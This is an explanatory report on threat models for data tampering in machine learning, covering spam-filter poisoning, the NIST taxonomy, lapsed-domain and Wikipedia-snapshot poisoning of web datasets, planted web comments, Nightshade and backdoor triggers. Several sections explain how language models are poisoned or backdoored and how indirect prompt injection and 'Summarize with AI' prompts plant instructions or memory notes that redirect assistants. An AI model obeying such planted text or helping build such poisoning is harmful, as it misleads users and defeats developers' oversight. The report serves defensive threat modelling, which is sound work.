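# Threat models for data tampering in machine learning: who corrupts the data, what they want, and which defences follow

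## What data tampering is and what a threat model contains

Data tampering means deliberately changing the data that a machine learning system learns from or reads, so that the system behaves differently. Its targets include spam filters, malware scanners and a Microsoft chatbot. A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can change and what they know. Defenders write one before they choose defences, because a defence that stops one attacker can be useless against another. For example, screening incoming email does not stop an employee who can edit the training files.

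### Learning from data and reading data

A model is a program with a large number of adjustable values. During training, developers give it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the values until the model's outputs fit them. A spam filter's examples are old emails that somebody has marked as spam or legitimate. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, most of the examples are web text. A language model's training begins with its largest stage, which developers call pretraining, and continues with smaller stages of fine-tuning that shape the model for use. Once developers deploy a model, it starts to receive new inputs. Its values often stay fixed from then on, but some systems retrain on those inputs every week or continuously.

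Tampering with training data is data poisoning. The attacker adds examples or changes existing ones, and the effect ends up inside the model.

Other attackers change the model's inputs once it is in use, without altering the model itself. The oldest method is to alter an input directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes black and white stickers that made an image classifier misclassify road signs. Many language models now also use retrieval, which means they fetch documents while answering and the text becomes part of their input. This gives attackers further options. An attacker can plant a false document where the system will find it, or plant instructions in a web page or email so that the model follows them instead of its user. Planting instructions this way is called indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues explain that it works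 because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

Deleting a planted web page ends the attack that relied on it, but once a model has trained on a poisoned example, the developers have to retrain or repair the model to remove the example's effect. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. To use one, an attacker has to get the trigger into the training data and later into an input.

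### The parts of a threat model: a spammer and a filter

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines a threat model as a profile of attackers that covers their motivation and capabilities. In practice it helps to split the profile into motive, goal, capability and knowledge.

The spammer's motive is money, which he earns when people read his advertisements. His goal is the change in the filter's behaviour that would serve that motive, most obviously that the filter lets his mail through.

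An attacker's capability is what he can change. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues imagined an organisation that runs SpamBayes, a popular free filter, and periodically retrains it on all the mail its staff receive. Anyone who can email the organisation can therefore add to its training data. But they assumed that the attacker controls only the body of his emails, not the headers, and that his emails always enter the training data correctly labelled as spam.

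The attacker's knowledge varies more. He might know the exact wording of an email the victim will receive next week, or only that the victim writes in English.

Now put the parts together. Suppose first that the spammer can get his messages into the training data as legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues give a toy example. The pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" becomes "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that counts words and ignores their order cannot tell the two apart, so if it trains on the harmless version as legitimate, the pitch gets through later. (The filter has to retrain before the campaign starts, and a word like "Viagra" would be much harder to launder.)

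The labelling restriction closes that route, but the spammer can still ruin the filter. In the attack by Nelson and colleagues, he sends emails containing an entire English dictionary. SpamBayes gives each word a raw score of s / (s + h), where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. In an invented example, the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and "invoice" appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and in no spam, so its score is 0. Adding 101 dictionary emails labelled as spam raises s to 101/5,101, or 1.98%, while h stays at 0.4%, so the score rises to 0.83. A word found in 500 legitimate emails and 5 spam ones moves much less, from 0.01 to 0.17. The attack therefore does the most damage to less common words, which are the ones that mark a message as genuine correspondence.

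In the experiment, those 101 emails, about 1% of the training set, caused the filter to misclassify so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep using it. Once they turn the filter off, the spam reaches them. The 1% figure somewhat understates how much text the attacker added, because dictionary emails are very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail combined.

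So a single motive led to two different goals, and his capability decided which one he could pursue. The same paper describes a second attacker, a company that wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer. The company sends spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its staff, so that the filter learns to classify the bid as spam. This attacker needs the filter to stay switched on and the attack to go unnoticed.

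### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues wrote the most widely usable vocabulary for these threat models, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published in March 2025. They sort attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

For predictive systems, which classify or forecast, they recognise three goals:

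- **Availability breakdown:** other people can no longer get timely and reliable service from the system. Poisoning that degrades a model across the board belongs here.
- **Integrity violation:** the system produces outputs that suit the attacker. This covers backdoors and targeted poisoning, which changes the output for a few chosen inputs or topics.
- **Privacy compromise:** the system leaks restricted information, such as its training data or its parameters.

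Attackers of generative systems, which produce text or images, can have a fourth goal, called misuse enablement, which is to get around the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce. The attacker is usually a user typing prompts. Misuse enablement becomes data tampering when, for instance, somebody poisons the training data so that a secret word switches the restrictions off.

Older papers use some of these words differently. Nelson and colleagues call the blocked bid a targeted availability attack because legitimate mail fails to arrive. Under the NIST definitions, it fits better as an integrity violation because the filter still works for everyone else.

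The taxonomy lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems, although one of them, "label limit", is a restriction on the attacker. The last column shows how each of the six applies to the spammer.

| Capability | What it means | The spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserting or changing training examples | Yes, if the filter retrains on incoming mail |
| Testing data control | Changing the inputs that the finished model receives | Yes, he writes the mail |
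| Label limit | No control over the labels of the training examples | Applies to him: his mail enters training as spam |
| Query access | Submitting inputs and seeing the outputs | In part: he can send mail but seldom sees where it lands |
| Source code control | Changing the learning algorithm or a library it uses | No |
| Model control | Changing the model's parameters directly | No |

The list for generative systems is shorter: training data control, query access, model control and "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read at run time. Indirect prompt injection depends on resource control.

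Threat models sort attackers' knowledge into three grades. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user can see. A grey-box attacker falls in between, for example knowing the model's design but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. Their grades can be hard to apply. They class the 2008 spam-filter attacks as white-box, yet the basic dictionary attack requires only that the attacker know the victim's language and roughly how such filters learn.

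### Why the motive still matters

In this taxonomy, a "goal" is the property of the system that the attacker violates. The attacker's motives appear in the case histories but not in the classification. For example, many of the more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face recognition service ID.me in late 2020 were aimed at fraudulent unemployment benefits. Leaving motives out is reasonable for a technical vocabulary, since a poisoned file does the same damage whoever made it. General cybersecurity practice tends to include intent. Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, in *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, rate an adversary by capability, intent and targeting.

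Leaving the attacker's motive out of a threat model makes the attacker's goal harder to predict. A spammer benefits when a spam filter becomes unusable, so he can attack it conspicuously. The same attack would backfire on a bidder who wants the filter to hide a rival's bid, because people would start searching their spam folders.

The attacker's motive also suggests how much effort to expect. If hiding one competing bid raises a company's chance of a $1 million profit by ten percentage points, the attack is worth up to $100,000 to that company. No spammer will spend that much on a single mailbox. Barreno and colleagues assume, to simplify the explanation, that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, but say their argument does not depend on this. In practice, the two amounts often differ. For example, an organisation can lose a day of its mail so that a spammer can earn a few dollars.

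Knowing the attacker's goal also helps predict what would make them stop. A spammer moves on when other victims become easier to reach, and a bidder stops when the deadline passes. Somebody who wants to punish the organisation may continue in both cases.

However, motive is also the part of the threat model that defenders can observe least. A guess about it can help them decide which attacks to examine first, but it is a poor reason to assume that an attacker cannot do something. When in doubt about an attacker's capabilities, Barreno and colleagues follow the common practice in computer security and overestimate them.

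### Early history

The earliest work was theoretical. In 1988 Kearns and Li proved that a learner which must keep its error rate below ε can in general tolerate an attacker controlling less than ε/(1+ε) of its training examples, or about 9% if it may be wrong 10% of the time. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) treated the subject as a security problem. They sorted attacks by whether they alter training or only probe the finished system, whether they aim at particular inputs or any at all, and whether they let hostile inputs through or make the system unusable. The same year, in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) described what Vassilev and colleagues count as the first known poisoning attack. Its target was Polygraph, a research system that looked for byte strings common to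 all copies of a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) so that firewalls could block them. The SpamBayes attacks followed in 2008. Few cases have been documented outside research, and those involved systems that kept learning after release. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour, and Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day.

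### Tampering and accident

Training data is full of unintentional errors. People mislabel emails, sensors drift, and web pages contain mistakes. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that involve no adversary. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, warns that third-party data may be wrong by accident or by malice. It treats poisoned data and data drift as separate risks.

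A system that tolerates random noise may still fail when an attacker designs the noise. The designers of Polygraph, which generates signatures for detecting worms, reported that it could still find good signatures when 80% of its suspicious traffic was noise. Perdisci and colleagues defeated it with 50% by crafting the noise. Each copy of their worm sent out a decoy that shared some meaningless strings with it but lacked the strings the worm needed to work. The algorithm then paired each worm with its decoy and built signatures from the meaningless strings. Random noise would almost never share strings with each copy of the worm in this way.

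Training data can be correctly labelled and still be tampered with. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song point out that designers of learning algorithms mostly assume that examples come from an indifferent source, such as nature, or from a helpful teacher. Newsome, Karp and Song instead modelled a malicious teacher whose examples all carry correct labels. The attacker put irrelevant features into real worm samples, Polygraph treated them as essential, and the worm then dropped them to evade detection. In a scenario that favoured the defender, the worm reached 33% of vulnerable machines, when Polygraph could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5%.

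A single record often doesn't show whether an error was deliberate. An email with the wrong label looks the same whether the person who labelled it slipped or lied. The problem is worse for backdoors. Khaddaj and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues summarise, showed that without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. They could build a detector only after assuming that the attacker's pattern is the strongest one in the data, which is false if the attacker uses a weaker pattern.

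## Mapping where data enters and who can change it

Even when a defender cannot tell whether a bad record was a lie or a mistake, they can work out where it came from and who could have written it. A threat model starts with a list of every source of data that the system learns from or reads. For each source, the defender asks who can write to it, how soon a change would affect the system, and whether anyone could undo the effect.

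Here, anyone who can supply content that enters the data has write access, even without permission to edit a file. In the spam-filter example, that included everyone who could email the organisation. Support tickets, product reviews and bug reports give the people who submit them the same access. The list should therefore name those who supply each source's content as well as those who administer the storage.

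### Nine common sources

The timings below are typical, and real systems vary a good deal.

| Source | Who can change it | When a change takes effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Anyone who can publish or comment on a crawled page | After the next crawl and the next pretraining run, often months later | Retrain without the page |
| Dataset distributed as a list of links | Whoever controls the linked sites at the time of download | At the next download, then the next training run | Correct the list; retrain models that used the bad files |
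| Purchased data | The seller, its staff and its own suppliers | At the first training run after delivery | Retrain without it |
| User ratings | Anyone with an account | At the next round of fine-tuning | Drop the ratings and redo that round |
| Fine-tuning uploads | Whoever uploads the examples, and whoever wrote them | When the job finishes, often within hours | Delete the tuned copy and tune the original again |
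| Shared training across many devices | The owner of any device, or malware on it | At the next round of averaging | Go back to a version saved before the tampering |
| Downloaded model | Its publisher, anyone who takes over the publisher's account, and everyone who could write to its training data | On installation | Replace it and redo everything built on it |
| Retrieved pages | The author of any page the system can fetch | At the next fetch | Delete the page and any stored copy |
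| Tool outputs | Whoever runs the tool, or whose text it returns | Within the same task | Stop the task and clear any saved notes |

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish exact from approximate methods of removing one person's data from a model. Exact removal means retraining, which is expensive, either from scratch or from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Approximate methods adjust the finished model's parameters to cancel the influence of the unwanted records, which costs less but gives a weaker guarantee. A checkpoint helps only if it was saved before the bad data entered training. Developers usually shuffle pretraining data, so poison from the web is spread throughout the run and there may be no clean checkpoint. User ratings come in near the end of training, so a developer who distrusts them can go back to the model as it was before they were used.

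Some entries under "who can change it" are easy to get wrong. For example, a contract for purchased data names one seller, but that seller may have scraped the data, bought it from somebody else or paid contractors to write it. The NSA and its partner agencies advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that the supplier's systems are free from *known* compromised data, but an honest supplier could sign one without knowing that its data had been compromised.

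Ratings affect a language model indirectly. Developers collect ratings of which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Users who coordinate their ratings can therefore shift the language model's answers to questions that none of them asked.

In federated learning, each participant, such as a phone or hospital, trains on its own data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a coordinator, who combines them. This protects privacy but prevents the coordinator from checking the data for tampering. A dishonest participant can also send invented parameter changes without tampering with any data.

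Data that a system reads at run time takes effect much faster. Many language models now work as agents, which carry out a task by calling tools and reading the results. Vassilev and colleagues point out that each result goes back into the model's input, so a planted sentence in one result can redirect the next step. Removing the sentence afterwards does not recall an email that the agent has already sent. The text may also become stored data if the agent saves it in notes for later, or training data if the developer trains the next model on conversation logs. A good map records these routes too.

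### Buying the websites behind a dataset

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already write to the training set and asked what would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker with little money and no inside knowledge could get write access, and found two ways to do so.

The image dataset LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million web addresses, each with a caption. Distributing the images would take too much storage and raise copyright problems, so anyone training on the dataset downloads them from the original sites. Some of those sites have since let their domain names lapse. Anyone can buy a lapsed domain and serve new images at the old addresses, and later downloaders will pair them with the original captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning,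 because the person who compiled the list and the person who uses it see different images.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M for less than $60 a year by buying the lapsed domains that offered the most images per dollar. That share is about 40,000 images, at roughly 0.15 cents each. COYO-700M was vulnerable from the day it was released. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting links, and some had stopped working by then, so $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of the dataset.

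Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy. The replaced images all came from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. Because such an attacker could not edit captions, the researchers picked domains whose captions already suited the purpose. The model misidentified a chosen picture in the way they wanted in 60% of attempts. When they tried to make a safety filter classify a harmless picture as sexual, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

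To learn whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, they bought six domains from each of ten datasets, logged every request and returned a "not found" error each time. In six months they counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The researchers also checked whether anyone had already carried out this attack by looking for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. In the CC3M dataset they found one match, a speculator who returned an advertisement for every image request. They found none in LAION-400M, but they examined only a few thousand of the about 4 million domains that hosted at least one altered image. Most of the alterations had innocent causes, such as resizing.

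### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

The other entry point was Wikipedia, which anyone can edit but whose editors revert most vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia does not allow crawlers on its live site, so model developers train on the snapshots it publishes. A malicious edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor quickly removes it from the site.

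At the time, the English Wikipedia took a snapshot on the 1st and the 20th of each month. The software copied articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady pace over most of a day, so Carlini and colleagues could use the timing of earlier snapshots to predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker would have to edit the article before it was copied, but late enough that editors wouldn't revert the change first. Using 18 months of editing records, and making no edits themselves, they estimated that a malicious edit made at the best time would end up in the snapshot for 6.5% of articles.

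The 6.5% figure is better read as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets into a snapshot, about one in fifteen. It is often quoted as "6.5% of Wikipedia can be poisoned", but Carlini and colleagues did not expect anyone to achieve that, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. The estimate was deliberately low, and an attacker who cares about only three articles can try again at the next snapshot. Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets because their snapshots run on a more predictable schedule. Across the languages measured, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%.

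### What changed afterwards

Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes, and the most popular download tool has an option to check it. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

In early 2023, the nonprofit LAION responded to Carlini and colleagues by computing hashes for LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M. It later used them for a different purpose (LAION, 2024). That December, a Stanford researcher reported that the list included links to suspected child abuse images, and LAION withdrew it. By comparing its hashes and links with lists held by child protection organisations, LAION identified 2,236 links to remove without opening any of them. It could correct its own list but not the copies that other people had already made, and eight months after the withdrawal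 it was still urging laboratories to switch to the new version. Although nobody had tampered with the data in this case, a poisoned entry would remain in old copies in the same way.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also changed its schedule in January 2026. It dropped the mid-month snapshot, so an attacker now has one opportunity a month instead of two. It also began publishing the output of a new export system beside the old one. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, does not give poisoning as the reason for the change. The file of current article text stays on the old system, so the timing attack may still work there.

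### From a web comment to a training set

Lapsed domains and Wikipedia supply a small part of language models' training data. Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the openly published corpus behind the Olmo language models. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of pages from across the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies how attackers can get text into Common Crawl by posting comments on other people's websites.

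Graf and colleagues consider an attacker who is an ordinary web user with software that posts automatically. This person does not know which pages a developer will use and has no access to the developer's data, code or model, but can run the filtering tools that some developers publish. The attacker may want to influence people by making the model repeat a false claim or recommend a product. Another possible aim is to damage the model itself, for example by making it answer questions on some topic with gibberish or comply with harmful requests.

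A comment has to get through several steps before a model can learn from it. Graf and colleagues sampled 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of such pages, they replaced existing comments with planted question-and-answer pairs, about 37 words long on average, and ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3. The planted text survived text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, 71.9% of the time. Of the remaining pages, 5.5% passed the three filters that followed. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% suggests that a planted comment could get through these steps on about 0.13% of crawled pages.

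The arithmetic is easier to follow with an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, a number that Graf and colleagues take from earlier experiments on backdoors. At 0.13%, the attacker has to try roughly 190,000 pages:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker tries a page | | 190,000 |
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,645 |
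| The page passes rule-based filters (length, repetition, blocked sites) | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 255 |

The attacker needs to try fewer than 190,000 pages, because most of them have no comment section and posting software can skip those. About 6,300 successful posts on the remaining pages are enough.

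On the other hand, a page that shows comments may not accept them from strangers. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without creating an account. Because posting on real websites could have harmed users, they tested it only on their own installations of WordPress, the most common platform, with its default settings. Spam filters and moderators on live sites would stop some comments, which the 0.13% figure does not account for.

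The filters judge whole pages, so a planted comment benefits from the quality of the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, survival did not improve significantly. An attacker would probably gain more from choosing better pages than from writing better comments.

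Wording matters more when developers have a language model rephrase web text before training on it. In one test, a claim that one company is better than another survived rephrasing in 65.3% of documents. A backdoor trigger survived in 6.7%, and garbled text meant to make a model produce nonsense survived in 1.2%. So rephrasing protects much better against an attacker who wants to break the model than against one who wants to spread an opinion.

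Advertisements do not reach the corpus, even though buying advertising space looks like an even easier way for an attacker to put text on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl data, and 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders. Advertising networks fill a slot only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl does not do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose contents text extraction cannot capture. The little inline text they found was Google's own topic suggestions and stray code. A defender who ranked sources by how many people can write to them would therefore wrongly place advertisements near the top.

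### Whether the comments change a model

Planted text that reaches the corpus may not change a model trained on it, so Graf and colleagues also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3 web text with planted comments mixed in. The comments favoured one company over a rival: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so 52% to 55% of the time.

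When planted text made up 0.1% of the training text, the figure rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. At 0.001%, it rose by 3 points in the smallest model and 11 in the largest, so the larger models were more susceptible at low doses.

Graf and colleagues fine-tuned each model on ordinary chat and safety examples with no planted text, which removed much of the effect. At the 0.1% dose, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, while the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0. When the planted comments had no labels marking question and answer, which makes them harder to spot, nothing measurable remained in the largest model. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a shift of 2 or 3 points is hard to distinguish from zero.

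This makes comments a real route into the corpus, but the size of the threat is still unclear. The 250-document target comes from backdoor experiments, whereas these models learned a preference between companies, and success at one does not establish success at the other. The models are also tiny by current standards. The survival figures come from one open filtering pipeline, and a company that crawls the web itself and filters more strictly could get different ones. Another organisation would do better to run the same calculation on its own pipeline than to copy the 0.13% into its threat model.

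### When the map covers only the data a defender owns

A hypothetical travel company is building a booking assistant. It downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on 20,000 of its own support transcripts, lets it read hotel websites and connects it to a booking tool that returns room prices and guest reviews. The security team lists the transcripts and the internal policy documents, because those are on the company's servers, and restricts who can edit them.

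That list omits most of the people who can change what the assistant does. Hotels write the hotel pages, and guests write the reviews that the booking tool returns. Strangers across the web wrote the text that the open model was first trained on. Customers write their side of the transcripts. A hotel owner who wants more recommendations can put instructions for the assistant on the hotel's own website. He is allowed to edit that site, so there is no break-in for the company's access controls to detect.

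LAION made a similar mistake with LAION-5B. Before Carlini and colleagues contacted it, LAION had released a version of the dataset with hashes, but these covered only the text of each link and caption, not the images, which LAION did not hold. An attacker who bought a lapsed domain could have replaced the images hosted there without changing any of the hashes.

The map does not need to name everyone who writes on the web, which no company could do. For each source, the defender can trace the data back until they reach either a party who will take responsibility for it or a point where anybody can write. Entries such as "anyone with $60" or "anyone who can post a comment" are specific enough. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled datasets should not use them for now. The travel company would probably say that it doesn't use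 them, because it has never crawled a web page for training, but the model it downloaded was trained mostly on pages that somebody else crawled.

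## Listing outside actors and what they want

The travel company's full map would include hotel owners, guests, customers and everyone who publishes web pages, but very few of them will ever tamper with its data. A defender can narrow the list by starting with outsiders who have already tampered with data, or have announced that they intend to, and asking what each of them wanted, what they could change and what they would count as success. It also helps to ask what would make them stop, though a defender usually has to infer this because attackers rarely say.

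### Spammers and malware authors

Gmail's spam filter is trained partly on labels from users, who can report a message as spam or report one in the spam folder as legitimate. Bursztein (2018), who worked at Google, describes in *Attacks against machine learning* how some of the most advanced spammer groups exploited this by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

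These spammers had more control over the training data than the attacker in the SpamBayes experiments, whose mail always entered it labelled as spam. A spammer who also controls Gmail accounts can write a message and then choose its label. He succeeds if the filter stays on and lets his mail through. Bursztein does not say whether any of the four attempts succeeded.

The spammer's main cost is accounts. Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute. If a filter counts at most ten reports per account, a spammer who wants 100,000 false labels needs 10,000 accounts. He can still buy them on black markets, but he will probably give up once they cost more than the extra delivered mail earns him.

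Malware authors would gain in the same way from a virus scanner that learned to treat their programs as harmless. Bursztein mentions this possibility but gives no example. The nearest documented case is in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American research organisation MITRE maintains. In 2020, someone uploaded many mutated copies of one ransomware program to a malware database that security companies share. Some copies could not run, but scanners still assigned them to the same ransomware family. A classifier trained on such files could learn features that no working ransomware has. The uploader, whom MITRE lists as unknown, may have been a researcher testing a mutation tool.

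Malware authors can also buy an easier way to avoid detection. Bursztein describes underground services that test a malicious file against all antivirus software, and others that disguise the file until nothing detects it and offer a warranty. An author who can buy these services has little reason to spend months corrupting a shared database.

### Users who want a reaction

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from the people who talked to it. Users sent it racist and sexist messages, it began posting similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Some of the worst posts involved no learning, because users had found that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to.

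These users could only send messages, but that was enough to get what they wanted, a shocking post that other people would see and share within minutes. Someone with that goal would have little interest in poisoning a pretraining corpus and waiting months for a result that might never be visible. Losing an account matters little to them, so instead of relying on bans, a developer would do better to have someone check new conversations before the model learns from them.

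Trolls also attack ratings. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the app stores' rankings. Bursztein cites this as an example of people turning a feedback system against legitimate content. He also shows a black-market post about using Google's systems to take out a competitor. The two groups used much the same method, but only the black-market group would make money from getting a competitor's account banned.

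### Companies that want recommendations

Marketers tamper with data under their own names. Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning, in which a company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. When a visitor clicks it, the visitor's assistant opens with a pre-filled prompt containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants save notes about a user between conversations, so the instruction can affect answers weeks later.

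Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, including one that sold security products and others in health, finance and law. Microsoft counted only links that appeared in email traffic, so the practice is probably more common than it found. These counts are of attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked or how many recommendations changed. It could no longer reproduce some of the earlier effects.

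The attack alters an assistant's memory, not its training data. It reaches one user per click, and that user can delete the saved note. To influence everyone at once, a company would have to get text into web pages that assistants retrieve or that developers train on. Graf and colleagues experimented with this approach, using comments that favoured Citroen or Pfizer. State propagandists can use the same method for political ends.

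Publicity might deter marketers more than any other group, since they have customers and a reputation. But Microsoft removed the companies' names from the prompts it published, so these 31 have avoided that publicity. It is also unclear where marketing ends and tampering begins. A Monash University researcher told AdNews, for *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), that the same activity might be poisoning or a brand campaign, depending on your perspective. A reasonable dividing line is deception about who is speaking, so a company is advertising when it praises itself on its own website but tampering when it plants a note that the assistant will treat as the user's own preference.

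### How Nightshade alters an image

Image generators learn from pictures and captions, and developers have collected many of these from artists' websites without asking. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that artists can run on a picture before posting it. The altered picture looks almost the same to a person, but a model trained on it learns the wrong thing.

Suppose the aim is to make a model draw cats when users ask for dogs. Nightshade starts with an ordinary photo of a dog and a caption that mentions one. It then uses an openly available image generator to produce "a photo of a cat". Generators contain a feature extractor, a component that turns an image into a list of numbers representing its content. Nightshade makes small changes to the dog photo until its numbers are close to the cat image's.

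Let x be the dog photo, a the cat picture and F the feature extractor. Nightshade searches for a change δ that brings F(x + δ) as close as possible to F(a) while keeping the visible difference between x and x + δ below a fixed limit. This took Shan and colleagues an average of 94 seconds per picture on one graphics card. The caption still matches what a person sees, so a human reviewer has no reason to reject the pair, but a model trained on it learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

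A few such pictures can outweigh many clean ones because clean pictures of the same thing vary. One dog is asleep and another is half hidden by a sofa, so training on them shifts the model's parameters in different directions, while Nightshade's pictures all shift them in the same direction. There are also fewer clean pictures of any one thing than one might expect from the size of the datasets. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned images, over 92% of the nouns that Shan and colleagues examined appeared in less than 0.04% of captions.

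### What the Nightshade experiments measured

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four models: one they trained from scratch on a million images, and three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, that they updated with 100,000 new images each. About 100 poisoned images were enough to make a model draw the wrong thing most of the time, and 200 worked more than 84% of the time. Simply captioning cat pictures as dogs took 750 to 1,000 images to get similar results. A filter that checks whether captions match their images caught 89% of the miscaptioned pictures but only 47% of Nightshade's.

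After Shan and colleagues poisoned a model with 500 images and then trained it on 200,000 clean ones, the attack still worked 84% of the time.

The figure of 100 images comes from small training runs, and a larger run would probably need more. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed was on average about 2% of the number of clean images related to the same concept. If that ratio held for a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic, the totals would be:

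| Concept | Share of images related to it | Related images | Poisoned images needed (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anime | 0.036% | 216,000 | 4,300 |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19,700,000 | 394,000 |

Shan and colleagues did not test the ratio at that scale. If it holds, one illustrator could not spoil a model's output for "portrait", but a few hundred who agreed on a target might spoil its output for "anime". A company that regularly updates its model with small batches of new images is more exposed, because each poisoned image is a larger share of the batch.

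Poisoning one concept also damages related concepts. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog", the model also failed on "puppy" and "husky". With 200 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on the most closely related concepts and 5% on distant ones, about the error rate of a clean model. Poisoning 250 unrelated concepts at once made all the model's images worse, including those of "a person", which nobody had targeted. That took 25,000 poisoned images, a large number compared with the 100,000 clean images in the update. Still, many artists, each protecting their own subject, could together cause an availability attack that none of them had planned.

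### Detecting the poison and removing it

The original Nightshade paper tested several defences, such as dropping images with unusually high training error and having another model rewrite all the captions. No defence whose effect it measured lowered the attack's success rate by more than 6%. *LightShed* (2025) later detected 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones. According to the University of Cambridge, where some of its developers work, LightShed learns what the alterations look like from publicly available examples and then removes them. Nightshade is free to download, so anyone can make more examples. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that general-purpose models are enough. In its user study, people preferred images cleaned by OpenAI's GPT-4o to those cleaned by LightShed.

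A developer who detects a Nightshade image and leaves it out of training has done what the artist wanted. Shan and colleagues anticipated this, and wrote that even a perfectly detectable Nightshade would act as a "do-not-train" filter. The artist gains nothing if the developer instead removes Nightshade's changes and trains on the image.

### Poison Fountain and the "poison AI" movement

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, invites website owners to feed damaged data to AI companies' crawlers. According to Futurism, the project's website says that machine intelligence is a threat to the human species and that the project wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" in response. An anonymous member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies. The member argued against relying on regulation, saying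 the technology has already spread around the world.

Website owners hide the project's links in their pages, and crawlers that follow them receive code with deliberate mistakes. A commenter in *Poison Fountain*, a Hacker News thread that atomic128 started, posted a sample that gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres, about 1,000 too many, and subtracts a satellite's altitude where it should add it. A programmer skimming the file could easily miss both errors.

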